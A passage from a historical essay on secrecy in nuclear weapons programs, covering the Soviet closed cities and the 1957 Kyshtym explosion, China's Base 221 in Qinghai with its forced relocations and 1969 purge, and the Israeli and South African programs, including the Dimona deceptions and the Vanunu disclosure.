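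The rules on speech lasted much longer. New residents promised not to name the nearby towns, rivers and lakes, or to describe the route to the city. Censors read the mail, and people could not make personal calls to the outside. Nadezhda Kutepova, who grew up in Ozersk in the 1970s and 1980s, visited her grandmother every summer with strict instructions from her parents to break off the conversation and get away if a stranger asked where she was from. Her birth certificate says she was born in Chelyabinsk, the regional capital.

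The state treated the people who built the cities less well. Soldiers from the construction battalions had to sign 25-year pledges of silence when they left the army. Many prisoners went from the nuclear sites to the camps at Vorkuta and then into exile in the far north or Central Asia. Officials first let some of them return to central Russia in 1955. Villagers near a closed city needed permits to live in the zone around the fence and could not have overnight guests. Outsiders could not pick mushrooms there.

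### The ten cities

By the late 1950s the Soviet Union had ten closed nuclear cities. Bukharin gives these dates and functions:

| City | Soviet code name | Founded | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarov | Arzamas-16 | 1946 | Weapon design, warhead assembly |
| Novouralsk | Sverdlovsk-44 | 1946 | Uranium enrichment |
| Ozersk | Chelyabinsk-40, later Chelyabinsk-65 | 1947 | Plutonium, weapon components |
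| Lesnoy | Sverdlovsk-45 | 1947 | Uranium enrichment, then warhead assembly |
| Seversk | Tomsk-7 | 1949 | Plutonium, uranium enrichment, weapon components |
| Zheleznogorsk | Krasnoyarsk-26 | 1950 | Plutonium, made inside a mountain |
| Trekhgorny | Zlatoust-36 | 1952 | Warhead assembly |
| Zarechny | Penza-19 | 1955 | Warhead assembly |
| Zelenogorsk | Krasnoyarsk-45 | 1956 | Uranium enrichment |
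| Snezhinsk | Chelyabinsk-70 | 1957 | Weapon design |

About 750,000 people lived in the ten cities in the late 1990s. Sarov had about 83,000, and Ozersk is usually said to have had about 100,000. Bukharin and colleagues estimated that only about 130,000 of the residents worked at nuclear facilities, half of them on defense. The state had enclosed whole towns to control a minority of their residents, while most were children, pensioners, teachers, shop assistants and others who knew no nuclear secrets.

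Enrichment did not strictly require a closed city. The Soviet Union also enriched uranium at Angarsk in Siberia, which was an open town.

### Full shelves

Food and consumer goods remained the most obvious privilege. In the late 1980s, when shoppers elsewhere stood in long lines for food, a family moved to Krasnoyarsk-26 and found "the shelves were overflowing," one member later recalled. Planners laid the cities out to the best Soviet standards and gave residents more comfortable apartments than they could expect elsewhere. Medical care was also better, partly because the plants exposed workers to radiation.

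Gateway to Russia puts crime below the national average but gives no figures. If crime was lower, that may reflect who lived there more than how well the police worked. The KGB checked everyone who moved in, and people with criminal records could not live even in the zone outside the fence.

Evidence about schooling is indirect. Schweiger and colleagues found that, in the 2010 census, the share of people born by 1965 who had degrees was 5.5 percentage points higher in the Soviet research towns than in similar ordinary towns. The gap was 3.4 points among people born later, who include the children of the Soviet-era scientists. These children must have had decent schools, but they also had highly educated parents, and the census data don't show how much each contributed. The open research towns, at least, had no more museums or theaters per person than similar ordinary towns, and slightly fewer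 libraries.

### Why residents valued the fence

The historian Kate Brown's *Plutopia* (2013) compares Ozersk with Richland, the government-built town that housed Hanford's staff. Both towns made plutonium and gave their workers a higher standard of living than people nearby had. Brown told the Northwest News Network's *Twin Atomic Cities* (2013) that people in Ozersk used to joke that "if you drilled a hole through the ground, you'd end up in Richland."

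According to the Wilson Center, Brown found that most residents of Ozersk were patriotic about their work and happy to exchange their rights for material security. After the Soviet Union collapsed, they voted to keep the fence and the guards. Residents of Oak Ridge and Los Alamos had also objected when their government opened the gates, but the people of Ozersk had more to lose, because in a country of shortages the gate kept outsiders from buying up what was in the shops. Bukharin and colleagues add that people in the ten cities still favored separation in the 1990s, after the special supplies had ended, because they thought it protected them from crime.

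The vote is weaker evidence of contentment than it looks. The KGB had chosen the residents or their parents, and people who hated the place had reasons to leave once they could. The vote also took place when life outside was unusually poor and frightening, so it is weak evidence of how a young engineer felt about the fence in 1960. Brown herself allows for exceptions.

### The explosion of 1957

Secrecy helped determine the site of the plutonium plant. Planners first chose a remote place near the Ufa River, where the reactors would have needed cooling towers. In November 1945 Kurchatov warned Beria that steam from the towers would reveal the plant, especially in winter. He proposed a site beside Lake Kyzyltash, which held enough water to cool the reactors without towers. Others objected that pilots could navigate by the lake, but Kurchatov replied that this part of the Urals was full of lakes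 of similar shape. His site was chosen, which put the plant and its waste in a district of lakes and villages.

Secrecy also made the work inside more dangerous. Mikhail Gladyshev, who ran the plutonium purification shop, recalled that the security rules "bordered on insanity" and often threatened workers' safety. His staff packed plutonium paste into boxes and sent it on without knowing how much each box held, even though too much plutonium in one place can start a chain reaction. Workers knew uranium and other materials by code names that differed from plant to plant and changed from time to time.

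On September 29, 1957, an underground tank of liquid radioactive waste at the plant exploded after its cooling system failed. Most of the radioactivity fell close by, but about a tenth rose in a cloud that drifted northeast, away from the residential part of Ozersk and over farming villages. Officials waited a week or more before evacuating the three worst-hit villages, and eventually moved about 10,000 people without telling them why. A regional newspaper explained the glow in the sky as northern lights. Ozersk did not appear on maps, so historians call the accident the Kyshtym disaster, after the nearest town that did.

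The exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev mentioned the explosion in a British magazine in 1976, and the head of Britain's atomic energy authority dismissed the story as rubbish. Soviet censors allowed little honest writing about the nuclear industry until the Chernobyl reactor disaster of 1986 forced them to allow more. The Soviet government admitted the earlier explosion only in 1989.

It is hard to say whether a more open plant would have avoided the explosion. The press around Hanford was freer, but that plant also leaked waste and harmed workers and people living downwind. Brown thinks the two plants made each other worse, because Soviet managers knew a good deal about Hanford and used American shortcuts on waste to justify their own. The effect of secrecy after the accident is much clearer. Villagers outside the fence, who had none of the privileges, could not protect themselves from a danger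 that officials did not acknowledge, and engineers at other plants could not learn from the failure.

Some people in the region call themselves "white mice" because they believe the government used them for an experiment. Yet many residents of Ozersk thought of the city as a fenced-in paradise, according to The Guardian's *The graveyard of the Earth* (2016), which also calls it one of the most contaminated places on the planet. The trade Brown describes helps explain the residents' view. They saw the apartments and full shops every day, but they could not see the radiation, and the state had classified the facts about it.

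### How the Americans found the cities

The German scientists who went home in the 1950s gave Western intelligence much of its first information about the Soviet sites, the people who ran them and the methods they were trying. They remembered these details despite spending two years in less sensitive work before leaving.

The United States learned much about the closed cities from aerial and satellite photographs. The American pilot Gary Powers flew a U-2 spy plane over the Ozersk plutonium plant on May 1, 1960, shortly before a missile brought him down near Sverdlovsk. That August the United States began photographing the country from Corona satellites, which flew more than a hundred missions by 1972. Photographs from the later missions showed objects about six feet across. The security measures made the cities easier to recognize, because a closed nuclear city often appears in the photographs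 as a clear outline in the forest, with a compact modern town, a railroad line, and several separately fenced areas inside.

By 1965 American analysts had correctly identified nine of the ten cities. These were all the Soviet centers that produced plutonium or enriched uranium, plus Sarov, Lesnoy, Trekhgorny and Zarechny. Bukharin's list omits Snezhinsk, though the CIA did have a name for it, Kasli. The authorities in Moscow did not officially acknowledge the cities until 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, so for more than 25 years the cities' absence from Soviet maps misled Soviet citizens far more than it misled the CIA.

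Bukharin thinks it is unclear whether the CIA knew in the 1960s about the institutes and factories in Moscow, Novosibirsk and other large open cities that designed and made the non-nuclear parts of warheads. These sites had no special fence or reactor to photograph and sat among hundreds of other factories, so an ordinary city probably hid this work better than a forest would have.

The Soviet Union had more success in hiding what went on inside the buildings. Novouralsk started a pilot centrifuge plant in 1957 and had a full industrial one running by 1964. Yet in July 1964 American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to be enriching much uranium with centrifuges, because it had such large plants using the older method, which forced uranium gas through porous barriers. Analysts could estimate how much electricity the plants used from the photographs and a study of the power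 grid, but to learn how efficiently the plants used it, they would have needed someone who had worked there.

Weapon designs were harder to hide while the Soviet Union tested bombs in the open air. American aircraft and ground stations collected the fallout, and scientists at the American weapons laboratories used it to determine what the bombs contained and how well they had worked. The fences around the closed cities could not prevent this. The Americans lost their best source after the 1963 treaty moved the tests underground, and Soviet engineers later reduced the gas that escaped from the tunnels.

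The controls on people seem to have worked well. The KGB caught some who tried to pass on secrets, including a technician named Malyshev from a secret nuclear ministry site, whose case appears in the agency's 1967 annual report. The KGB's account of its own success deserves some suspicion, and it would not have listed the spies it missed. But American intelligence analysts also complained in their estimates from those years about how little they knew of what happened inside the plants. The returning Germans show the value of exit control. They were the least trusted people in the program and had seen the least, but they still told the West a great deal because they could leave.

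Secrecy harmed the engineers, too. One Soviet participant in the centrifuge project thought the ban on patenting the design abroad, which had left Gernot Zippe free to patent it, had done enormous damage to morale and the economy.

### A rival for Sarov

In July 1954 the Soviet government decided to set up a second weapons design institute. It was at Snezhinsk in the Urals, 20 kilometers north of Ozersk, which could supply it with plutonium parts and lend it builders. Bukharin and colleagues write that the government wanted a second institute because hydrogen bombs had created more work than Sarov could handle, the new institute might survive if a war destroyed the first, and each could check the other's designs. According to Schweiger and colleagues, officials also wanted the two cities to compete. The United States had made a similar decision two years earlier, when it founded a rival to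 Los Alamos at Livermore, an ordinary town in California.

Competition partly made up for the lack of outside critics. At Sarov, only colleagues with the same assumptions and the same boss could find a designer's mistakes. A second team with the same clearance could criticize the work without revealing secrets. To set up that team quickly, the ministry moved about a third of Sarov's design staff to Snezhinsk. This must have limited the variety of ideas at first, since the new critics had learned their trade from the people they were supposed to criticize.

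The new institute at Snezhinsk helped design and test the first Soviet hydrogen weapon to enter service, in 1957, and tested a bomb entirely of its own design in 1961. It later designed dozens of warheads, some in parallel with Sarov. It also designed 14 types of nuclear explosive for civilian jobs, such as closing gas wells and making underground cavities, and engineers set off nine of them in 70 explosions between 1968 and 1988. By 1997 Snezhinsk had designed about 60 percent of the long-range warheads Russia had in service and over half of the shorter-range ones.

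These numbers show that a new closed city could become productive within a few years if the state filled it with experienced people. They are weaker evidence that rivalry made the weapons better. Much of Snezhinsk's share came from a division of labor in which it designed most of the bombs, artillery shells and submarine missile warheads. When its workload became too heavy, the ministry moved the design of air-defense missile warheads to Sarov.

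### The study of the science cities

The best evidence on what the cities did for science in general is the comparison by Schweiger and colleagues of Soviet science cities with ordinary towns, since weapon counts are a poor measure of it. The main difficulty was finding towns that were alike before the state stepped in. They started with 84 Russian municipalities that contained at least one science city and 2,250 that did not. For each, they recorded location, climate, distance from railroads and borders, population in 1897, 1926, 1939 and 1959, and the number of universities, State Bank branches and defense plants around the end of the war. The four population figures let them match towns that had been growing at similar rates.

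They then paired every science city with the ordinary municipality that had the smallest value of

$$m_{sz} = (x_s - x_z)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1/2}\,W\,\Sigma^{-1/2}\,(x_s - x_z)$$

Here $x_s$ and $x_z$ list the characteristics of the science city and the ordinary town. The matrix $\Sigma$ adjusts for how much each characteristic varies and how closely it is related to the others, so that a difference of a thousand people doesn't outweigh a difference of one university. The researchers searched for the weights in $W$ that made the two groups most alike overall, and accepted only exact matches on a few characteristics, including whether the town was closed.

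The method assumes that officials choosing among similar towns did not favor those with better prospects. Soviet planning makes this fairly plausible. The researchers asked the economic historian Mark Harrison how leaders chose the sites, and he guessed that they did it more or less at random.

The 2020 version of the study paired 79 science cities with ordinary towns. The share of residents with degrees was about 4.5 percentage points higher in the science cities. Inventors in the average science city also filed eight or nine more applications with the European Patent Office between 2006 and 2015 than those in the paired towns, after dividing the credit for joint inventions. The average ordinary municipality in Russia had about two. To explain away either result, an unmeasured advantage would have had to raise a town's odds of becoming a science city more than fourfold. Leaving out the 14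 towns that had regained state support as official science cities narrowed the gap in degrees only slightly, but reduced the gap in patent applications to about three and a half. Satellite measurements of light at night, a rough guide to economic activity, showed no sign that the ordinary towns were catching up between 1992 and 2010.

The version published in 2022 uses 78 pairs and reaches much the same conclusions. CEPR's *Long-run effects of R&D place-based policies*, a summary of that version, reports that skilled workers in the science cities earned about $250 a month more than those in similar towns, and unskilled workers $100 to $120 more. It also tentatively estimates that a government would have to pay a subsidy worth about 150 percent of the local wage to recreate such concentrations of skilled people today. The Soviet state never had to find out how much people would need to be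 paid to move, because it could assign them.

These findings do not measure the effect of closing a city. Only about a fifth of the science cities were closed, and the researchers matched closed ones with other closed towns, typically ones with a military base and no research. That was the right choice for isolating the effect of research, but it removes the effect of closure from the comparison. Five closed science cities had no match, four of them the nuclear cities of Lesnoy, Seversk, Zelenogorsk and Zheleznogorsk. Russia's statistics agency does not publish wage figures for closed towns, so the findings on pay cover only the open ones.

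In the test that comes nearest to the question, the study compared towns specializing in nuclear, aviation and rocket work with the rest, and found practically no difference in patents and only a hint of one in education. But many of the aviation and rocket towns were open, so specializing in secret work is a poor proxy for closure. Patents are also a poor measure of the nuclear cities' main work, because warhead designs are not filed as European patents.

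A better test would compare closed and open towns that did the same work. Few such pairs exist, because the Soviet Union usually closed a town when its work was secret enough. The closest is Angarsk and Zelenogorsk, which both enriched uranium though only Zelenogorsk was closed, but one pair isn't enough to settle the question.

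## China's weapons base in Qinghai, 1958–1995

Soviet advisers helped China choose the site for its own closed weapons town. The Soviet Union had promised China technology, training and a sample atomic bomb, and in 1958 its experts approved Jinyintan, a grassland in Haiyan County in the western province of Qinghai. *The Agony of Jinyintan* (Yin, 2021) is an account of the place by a former police official who worked in the province in the 1960s. Staff called the site Factory 221 or Base 221. Outsiders knew it as the Qinghai General Machinery Factory or the Qinghai Mine, and the name Jinyintan disappeared from maps and newspapers.

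Zhang Changshun, a construction engineer who arrived in 1960, remembered a flat, treeless, thinly populated plain 3,300 meters up and ringed by hills. His memoir, Seetao's *We built the 221 factory in the grassland* (2021), puts the base about 120 kilometers from Xining, the provincial capital. That was close enough for a railway line, and the base was very far from the coast, where American and Taiwanese forces were strongest. These features probably made the site attractive despite its altitude. The restricted zone covered 1,170 square kilometers, and the factory areas inside it stood three to five kilometers apart.

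The base's remoteness did little to hide it from foreign governments. According to Yin, American and Taiwanese intelligence sent U-2 spy planes over it from its early days, and in 1964 the CIA knew from satellite photographs that China was about to test a bomb. American officials considered bombing the base. After China and the Soviet Union fell out, the staff also received a warning that the Soviets were preparing to destroy the base, and Zhang's crew spent their rest time digging foxholes.

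### Clearing the grassland

Tibetan and Mongolian herders lived on the land. By Yin's count, the state moved 1,715 households, or 9,325 people, to make room for the base. Phayul's news report *Forty years after China’s first nuclear blast, sheep graze at research base* (2004) gives only 3,000 and cites no source. Yin's figure deserves more weight because he wrote the report of an official investigation in 1963 and had access to county files.

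Families had two or three days to pack, sometimes only one night, and could take three yaks to carry their belongings. Beginning on October 20, 1958, police and militiamen marched 4,832 of them to two other counties, hundreds of kilometers away. One group met a blizzard in the mountains and walked for 26 days. Yin reports 304 deaths among the 2,183 people bound for Qilian County and more than 400 among the 2,649 bound for Gangcha County, about one person in seven overall. The Qilian figure comes from a list of arrivals, so a few of those counted as dead may have run away. The translation of his article gives the number of arrivals as 879, but only 1,879 fits his count of the dead. Local officials would not let his team visit the settlements to check.

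That summer and autumn, the police had also arrested 734 people in a county of about 19,000, accusing them of plotting a rebellion under cover of hunting wolves. Most belonged to wolf-hunting teams that the county had organized. Seventeen died under interrogation, and only 63 had a trial.

The base was only one cause of these arrests. Officials were forcing herders all over Qinghai to hand their animals to cooperatives, and that April the army had put down a revolt in another county. But the authorities also cited the safety of the base to justify the arrests, and they kept using that justification. In 1965 the police official who had directed the Haiyan case argued that the case had protected the bomb but left the roots of the plot in place. He went after the leaders of Qilian County, in a case that drew in 414 people, 34 of whom killed themselves.

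Official accounts of the move are much gentler. In Xinmin Evening News' *戈壁一声巨响 中国挺起脊梁* (2019), the prefecture's first governor, a revered Buddhist lama, moves his own family first and goes from home to home to calm the others. That may well be true, but herders whose neighbors had just gone to prison were hardly free to refuse. The Independent's *Plant 221*, a reprint of a 2018 New York Times article, reports that displays at the site's museum presented the move as voluntary and said the herders had received thousands of sheep. It also quotes a survivor who told a Mongolian researcher, "We weren't counted as humans."

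### Transfers without explanation

The state transferred scientists to the program as it transferred soldiers. Deng Jiaxian, a physicist with a doctorate from Purdue University, had returned to China in 1950. He was 34 when Qian Sanqiang, who led the program's scientific side, picked him in 1958 to work on the theory of the bomb. Deng's wife, Xu Luxi, recalled that he came home and said he had a new job but could not tell her where it was or what it involved. He spent the next 28 years in the program, and the Chinese press first described his work in June 1986, a month before he died of cancer. This account comes mainly from Xu and from official tributes, which present his silence as an example to others.

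Wang Ganchang, an experimental physicist already known abroad, gave up his name as well. He worked as "Wang Jing" for 17 years.

Lower-ranking recruits knew even less. Dong Zhiyong, a 22-year-old soldier in a transport squadron, arrived in 1958 expecting to grow potatoes. *Factory 221* (Liu 2015) describes how Dong hauled building materials and later hazardous loads without learning what they were for, driving at under ten kilometers an hour with guard vehicles in front and behind. After their service, soldiers like Dong told their families they had been growing potatoes.

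Inside the base, employees could not discuss their work with other units, and different units took different routes to their workshops. Only a few leaders and experts had passes that let them walk around freely. These rules were much closer to those of wartime Oak Ridge than to those of Los Alamos, which held a weekly colloquium. Security officers read incoming and outgoing mail, and Yin thinks some of the letter writers never knew. People who revealed secrets, usually by accident, could lose their jobs or be sent to a labor camp.

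Some workers' families eventually joined them at the base. Lin Xuerong arrived in 1958, and his wife later brought their son and two daughters from Shandong province. The son, Lin Jiuxing, went to the base's technical school and then worked in the transport department, like his father, according to *Once Secret, China's Atomic City Opens Its Doors to History* (Wang and Zheng, 2026).

### Hunger

Construction coincided with the famine of 1959–1961, which killed tens of millions of people. When Zhang arrived, winter temperatures fell to minus 25 degrees Celsius, and he woke with a layer of sand on his quilt. Men carried water from wells a kilometer away or melted snow. The grain ration was 24 catties a month, about 400 grams a day, with no vegetables and hardly any oil. Workers drank diluted soy sauce paste to fill their stomachs, and many swelled up and became too weak to work. On Sundays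 they dug for potatoes and radishes that the farms had missed. The crew's Communist Party secretary led them in collecting dung and clearing land for crops.

The government sent food. A museum caption quoted by Phayul mentions millions of kilograms of soybeans and 40,000 cattle and sheep from around the country. Chinese histories also credit Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw the weapons programs, with persuading the navy and regional army commands to donate food for defense scientists. Official accounts are the only evidence for these shipments, and it isn't clear how much reached construction crews like Zhang's. The program's leaders may have put the specialists first, which would explain the swollen legs despite the donations. The cattle and sheep went to pasture that the state had just cleared of herders, and some 20,000 of the herders' own livestock had died on the march.

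Little in these accounts resembles the privileges of the Soviet closed cities. Liao Tianli, a writer who has interviewed scientists from the base, thinks many of them did whatever Mao told them. They were also building a weapon for a country that both superpowers were threatening, and in a famine even a poor ration from a priority project was worth having. They had little chance to refuse the work, so their staying is weak evidence of how willing they were.

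### Building the two bombs

In June 1959 the Soviet Union broke its promise to supply a sample bomb, and the Chinese named their project 596 after the date. The Soviet experts soon left. They had provided no plans for the base's most important factory area, which was to handle radioactive material, so Chinese engineers designed it themselves. Zhang and two colleagues went to the design institute in Beijing and wrote the construction plan in a guest house, using a bed as a desk. The designers had not finished the drawings, so they described the buildings and made sketches.

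The base was largely complete by June 1964. Its staff made explosive parts and other components, tested them and assembled the finished weapons, according to FAS's *Northwest Nuclear Weapons Research and Design Academy*. Researchers could watch the test explosions through holes in a concrete wall, which tourists can still see. Liu adds that the first 16 bombs all left the base for the Lop Nur test site in the Xinjiang desert. China set off its first atomic bomb on October 16, 1964, and its first hydrogen bomb in June 1967.

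Much of the theoretical work was done in cities, however. The weapons institute had started in Beijing, where Deng's group worked out the theory of the atomic bomb with mechanical calculators and abacuses. In the autumn of 1965 the physicist Yu Min took a team to Shanghai to use a fast computer there, and in a few months they found the principle that made the hydrogen bomb work. The Chinese designers, like Andrei Sakharov in Moscow, had their best idea outside a closed site. The base provided space for explosives, workshops and a place to assemble the parts.

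These accounts of the theoretical work come almost entirely from insiders. For example, in *Zhou Guangzhao and China's endeavor for nuclear weapons science and technology* (2025), Wu, Wang and He, who all work at a Beijing institute that belongs to the weapons program, credit the physicist Zhou Guangzhao with breakthroughs on the atomic, hydrogen and neutron bombs. The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that China succeeded because its leaders largely respected the professional independence of the bomb's scientists while political campaigns disrupted the rest of the country. His explanation is plausible up to 1967.

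### The purge

In 1966 Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, a campaign to purge the party and society of his supposed enemies. The base was suspect because the Soviets had helped set it up, and rival factions there began to fight. The worst came in 1969, when a drive to "clean up" class enemies reached the workshops. Over two years, interrogators persecuted more than 4,000 employees. They investigated over 80 percent of the managers of workshops and departments and 90 percent of the senior and mid-level scientists and technicians. Torture injured or disabled more than 310 people, more than 40 killed themselves, and the authorities executed five. Yin takes these figures from a 2010 article by Wang Jingheng.

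Wei Shijie, a physicist who worked with explosives at the base, also says that officials detained about 4,000 people and that about 50 died. Another account that Phayul cites gives 59 deaths. The two death tolls are close, but they may not be independent. Wei saw interrogators club Qian Jin, one of the base's leading scientists, who died a few days later.

The violence of 1969 came too late to delay either bomb. Phayul suggests political turmoil may explain why the nuclear program slowed after 1967, but the state was also moving the work elsewhere by then, and there is no good way to separate the two effects.

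Mao's followers attacked scientists all over China, so isolation did not cause the purge, but it left the victims with almost nobody to turn to. Security officers read their letters, soldiers controlled the gates, and many of their families did not know where they were. The secrecy rules also made accusations easy, because anyone who knew secrets could be a spy.

Deng escaped the campaign through Chen Ning Yang, a Nobel laureate in the United States who had known him since childhood. Yang visited China in 1971 and asked to see him. Deng's family says that he was in Qinghai at the time, under political attack with other theorists, and that Premier Zhou Enlai had him brought back to Beijing. Technicians without such connections had to wait for the campaign to end.

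### Sichuan, closure and the museum

In the late 1960s China began moving vital defense plants to what planners called the "third line", inland regions that would be hard for an invader to reach. The Qinghai base remained the main center for making weapons until the early 1970s. Design and production eventually moved to Mianyang in Sichuan province (Arms Control Wonk, 2005).

In 1987 the government decided to close the Qinghai base. Phayul's *China nuclear site made museum* (2003), citing the state news agency Xinhua, links the decision to China's demand for a worldwide ban on nuclear weapons. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, because China kept testing until July 1996. A simpler explanation is that the work had already moved to Sichuan.

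Xinhua announced in 1995 that the site was fully decommissioned, and the local government took it over. The residential quarter became the town of Xihai, now the seat of the prefecture. Xinhua also declared the land environmentally safe after years of cleaning, and residents told a reporter in 2004 that scientists came from Beijing every year to measure radiation. Both assurances depend on the state's own measurements. Some veterans say the base did not protect them properly from radiation, and Wei has campaigned for better medical care. Liu writes that veterans' children suffer leukemia, birth defects and mental disabilities at rates sometimes more than a thousand times higher than usual. He gives no source, and the figure is too extreme to accept without one.

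The state resettled the staff in several provinces, including Hebei and Shandong. In 2015, about 500 veterans, including Dong, were living in Hefei, the capital of Anhui province. Some families kept ties to the base. Lin Xuerong died there in 1983, and his widow left his grave there when the family moved away. After she died in 2017, her children brought her ashes back to be with him.

In 2001 sheep were grazing among the base's crumbling factory walls. A memorial hall opened in 2009 and received about 346,000 visits in 2025, according to Wang and Zheng. Lin Jiuxing helped to design it. A corridor outside the hall carries the names of more than 30,000 people who worked at the base. Unless the names are incomplete or leave out most of the guards, this casts some doubt on the usual estimate that 30,000 scientists, workers and guards lived there at its peak. When the New York Times reported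 on the hall in 2018, foreigners still could not enter, and the displays did not mention the purge. Wei said that some former officials of the base had urged him not to dwell on the purge.

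## Small secret teams in Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, 1950s–1998

By 1958, the year China cleared the herders from Jinyintan, Israel was excavating the site of a secret reactor in the Negev desert, beside a road that anyone could drive along. It did not build a closed city for the people who worked there, and neither did South Africa or Pakistan when they developed nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s. Their employees lived mostly among civilians, and the three governments relied on cover stories, background checks and the employees' discretion to keep the work secret. All three countries succeeded in building nuclear weapons, but foreign governments suspected them long before South Africa and Pakistan acknowledged their programs. Israel has still not acknowledged its own.

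Only the teams that designed and assembled the weapons were small. The plants that produced the plutonium and enriched uranium were much harder to hide. Each government eventually acknowledged that its plant existed but lied about its purpose.

### Dimona

The historian Avner Cohen has reconstructed much of the Israeli program from American documents, because Israel keeps its own nuclear archives sealed. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion put Shimon Peres, a 32-year-old defense official, in charge of starting it (Cohen and Burr 2015, *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project*). France agreed to build a reactor near the desert town of Dimona, and Norway sold Israel the heavy water to run it. Israel also bought a small American research reactor, partly as camouflage for the French one. It mainly wanted to hide the project from the United States, which opposed the spread of nuclear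 weapons and could have pressed the French to stop.

Israel did little to hide the workforce building its reactor. *Construction Work on Israel's New Atomic Reactor is Kept No Secret*, a 1960 report by the news agency JTA, describes buses full of construction workers leaving the city of Beersheba for the site each morning. French engineers lived in Beersheba in a block of modern buildings, drove cars with French number plates and had opened a school for their children. The report was a rebuttal of American complaints about deception, and its Israeli sources maintained that no government knew about the reactor because none had asked. But a visitor could easily have checked whether the French school existed. The journalist Seymour Hersh, quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, describes more secrecy. He says the French workers could not write home directly and sent their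 letters through a false post office box in Latin America. Both accounts could be true, because the people of Beersheba could see the French for themselves, while a careless letter could have started a political argument in Paris.

In September 1960 the American ambassador, Ogden Reid, flew near the site in a helicopter with Addy Cohen, an Israeli treasury official. When one of the Americans asked about the construction, Cohen said it was a textile plant. In 2015, at 87, he insisted he had made this up on the spot, thinking of a real textile plant nearby. But in December 1960 he had told the Americans "that was our story at the time", which sounds more like an agreed line.

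The secret was already leaking by the time of the flight. That July an American businessman had heard about the reactor from an Israeli oil executive and told the embassy in Tel Aviv. British and American military attachés photographed the site, and their pictures clearly show the reactor's dome. In December American intelligence analysts concluded that making plutonium for weapons was at least one major purpose of the site.

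Cohen and Burr nevertheless consider the episode a great success for Israeli secrecy. Israel had hidden the project from Washington for about three years after the deal with France, and they argue that American pressure on France and Norway a year or two earlier might have ended it. Their claim can't be tested, but the project did depend on those two suppliers at the time, and by late 1960 it had become much harder to stop.

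Ben-Gurion then told parliament that Dimona was a research reactor for industry, agriculture, health and science. Israel told visiting American inspectors the same story for years, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. The inspectors twice cleared the site after tours that their hosts had deliberately cut short. They never found the plutonium extraction plant, which Israel had built beneath a little-used building.

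### A weapons group without critics

Dimona eventually had about 2,700 employees, of whom only 150 worked in the underground plant, Machon 2, according to Hersh's *The Samson Option*, as reproduced on the blog Exploring Real History (2018). The staff lived in ordinary towns such as Beersheba and the town of Dimona, and those who worked in Machon 2 needed a special pass to enter.

Work on the weapon itself went to Rafael, the defense ministry's weapons laboratory. Its technical director, Avraham Hermoni, described how the project was managed in *Summary of Interview with Avraham Hermoni by Avner Cohen* (1992). Nobody gave the scientists specifications, so they wrote their own. Hermoni once sent Peres a list of options and said which one he would choose if he got no answer. Peres did not reply. Rafael's critics had no independent information, and officials at the ministry knew so little that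 a scientist could offer them three alternatives, two of them obviously bad, and be sure of getting the one he wanted.

The work also suffered. When Hermoni took over, the project had no realistic timetable, and its engineers were spending time on problems already solved in published journals. Hermoni says he corrected these flaws, so he may exaggerate them, though the lack of supervision does not flatter him. Soviet designers in the closed city of Sarov had a similar shortage of outside critics. Rafael had the same problem without a closed city, which suggests that secrecy does much of this damage even without a fence.

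### The silence, and Vanunu

Cohen writes in an essay for the National Security Archive that Israel has never authorized any insider to tell the story of its nuclear program. When war broke out in 1973, the head of the atomic energy agency ordered his staff to stop communicating with anyone in writing. The secrecy protected the program's details, but the public still guessed that Israel had the bomb. In a poll in about 1976, 62 percent of the Israelis questioned were convinced that it did, according to MERIP's *Recipe for an Israeli Nuclear Arsenal* (1986).

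The secrecy also caused a dangerous mix-up. Shortly before the 1967 war, officials hid a plutonium core, the part of a bomb that explodes in a chain reaction, in a former British police station outside Gedera. Elie Geisler, who was guarding it with border police, told Cohen decades later that Colonel Yitzhak Yaakov, who oversaw the military's weapons program, had arrived with army cadets and demanded to be let in. Nobody had told Geisler to expect him. Geisler warned him that using force would spill Israeli blood, then broke protocol by telephoning a superior, who said someone had forgotten to pass on the message. Gross's *Israel had plutonium core ready to turn into nuke in '67 war* recounts the incident and reports that the authorities arrested Yaakov in 2001 over a memoir he had written, and that a court gave him a two-year suspended sentence.

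Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, did far more damage to the secret than either of these officials. He started at Dimona in 1977 and worked in Machon 2. He also studied philosophy part-time at the university in Beersheba, and his political contacts with Arab students there worried security officers. A technician in a Soviet closed city would probably never have met such students. Dimona laid Vanunu off in November 1985, along with 180 others, to cut costs. By then he had smuggled a camera into Machon 2 and taken more than 60 photographs.

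Vanunu took the pictures to a British newspaper, whose reporters questioned him for four weeks and had nuclear scientists check his account. The Sunday Times' *Revealed* (1986), published on October 5, estimated that Israel had 100 to 200 nuclear weapons, about ten times the previous estimate. Israeli agents had already lured him from London to Rome, kidnapped him and shipped him to Israel. A court tried him in secret and sentenced him to 18 years, more than 11 of which he spent in solitary confinement. When he was released in 2004, he had not been inside Dimona for almost twenty years, but the government still barred him from leaving the country and from speaking to foreigners without permission.

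The disclosure did Israel little harm abroad. Most Western governments did not want to press it on nuclear weapons while also pressing it to give up territory, according to the Jewish Virtual Library, and the higher estimates made its arsenal more frightening to its enemies. The secrecy has probably done more harm to Israelis. In *The Worst-Kept Secret*, Cohen condemns it as undemocratic, and the Arms Control Association's *Wrestling With Nuclear Opacity*, a review of the book, notes that the program does not get the yearly legislative scrutiny that American weapons work does. Former Dimona workers did not describe safety failures on Israeli television until 2002, according to Moss's *Israel*, an article for an anti-nuclear news service.

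### A workshop outside Pretoria

South Africa's program is easier to study because it ended, although most of the evidence comes from people who ran it, including Waldo Stumpf, the head of the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, who chaired the committee that dismantled the weapons. According to Stumpf (1995), the work began as secret research into explosives for mining and construction, which the government approved in 1971. Only three engineers worked on the early calculations and ballistics. According to a history by the physicist David Albright on the website of the Institute for Science and International Security, a small team used a laboratory at an explosives plant in the Cape in 1972 and 1973, and an official later doubted that the plant's managers knew what the team was doing.

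The uranium plant was harder to conceal. So many people had learned about it by 1970 that the government announced it, describing it as a commercial venture. *Out of (South) Africa* (Horton, 1999), a study for the American air force, says visitors in the 1970s reported that the scientists were proud of their nuclear research and talked about it privately. The engineers also didn't try to hide the equipment at their test site in the Kalahari Desert, and a Soviet satellite spotted it in August 1977. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent a message to President Jimmy Carter. An American satellite confirmed the find, and South Africa canceled the test under pressure from both superpowers and France.

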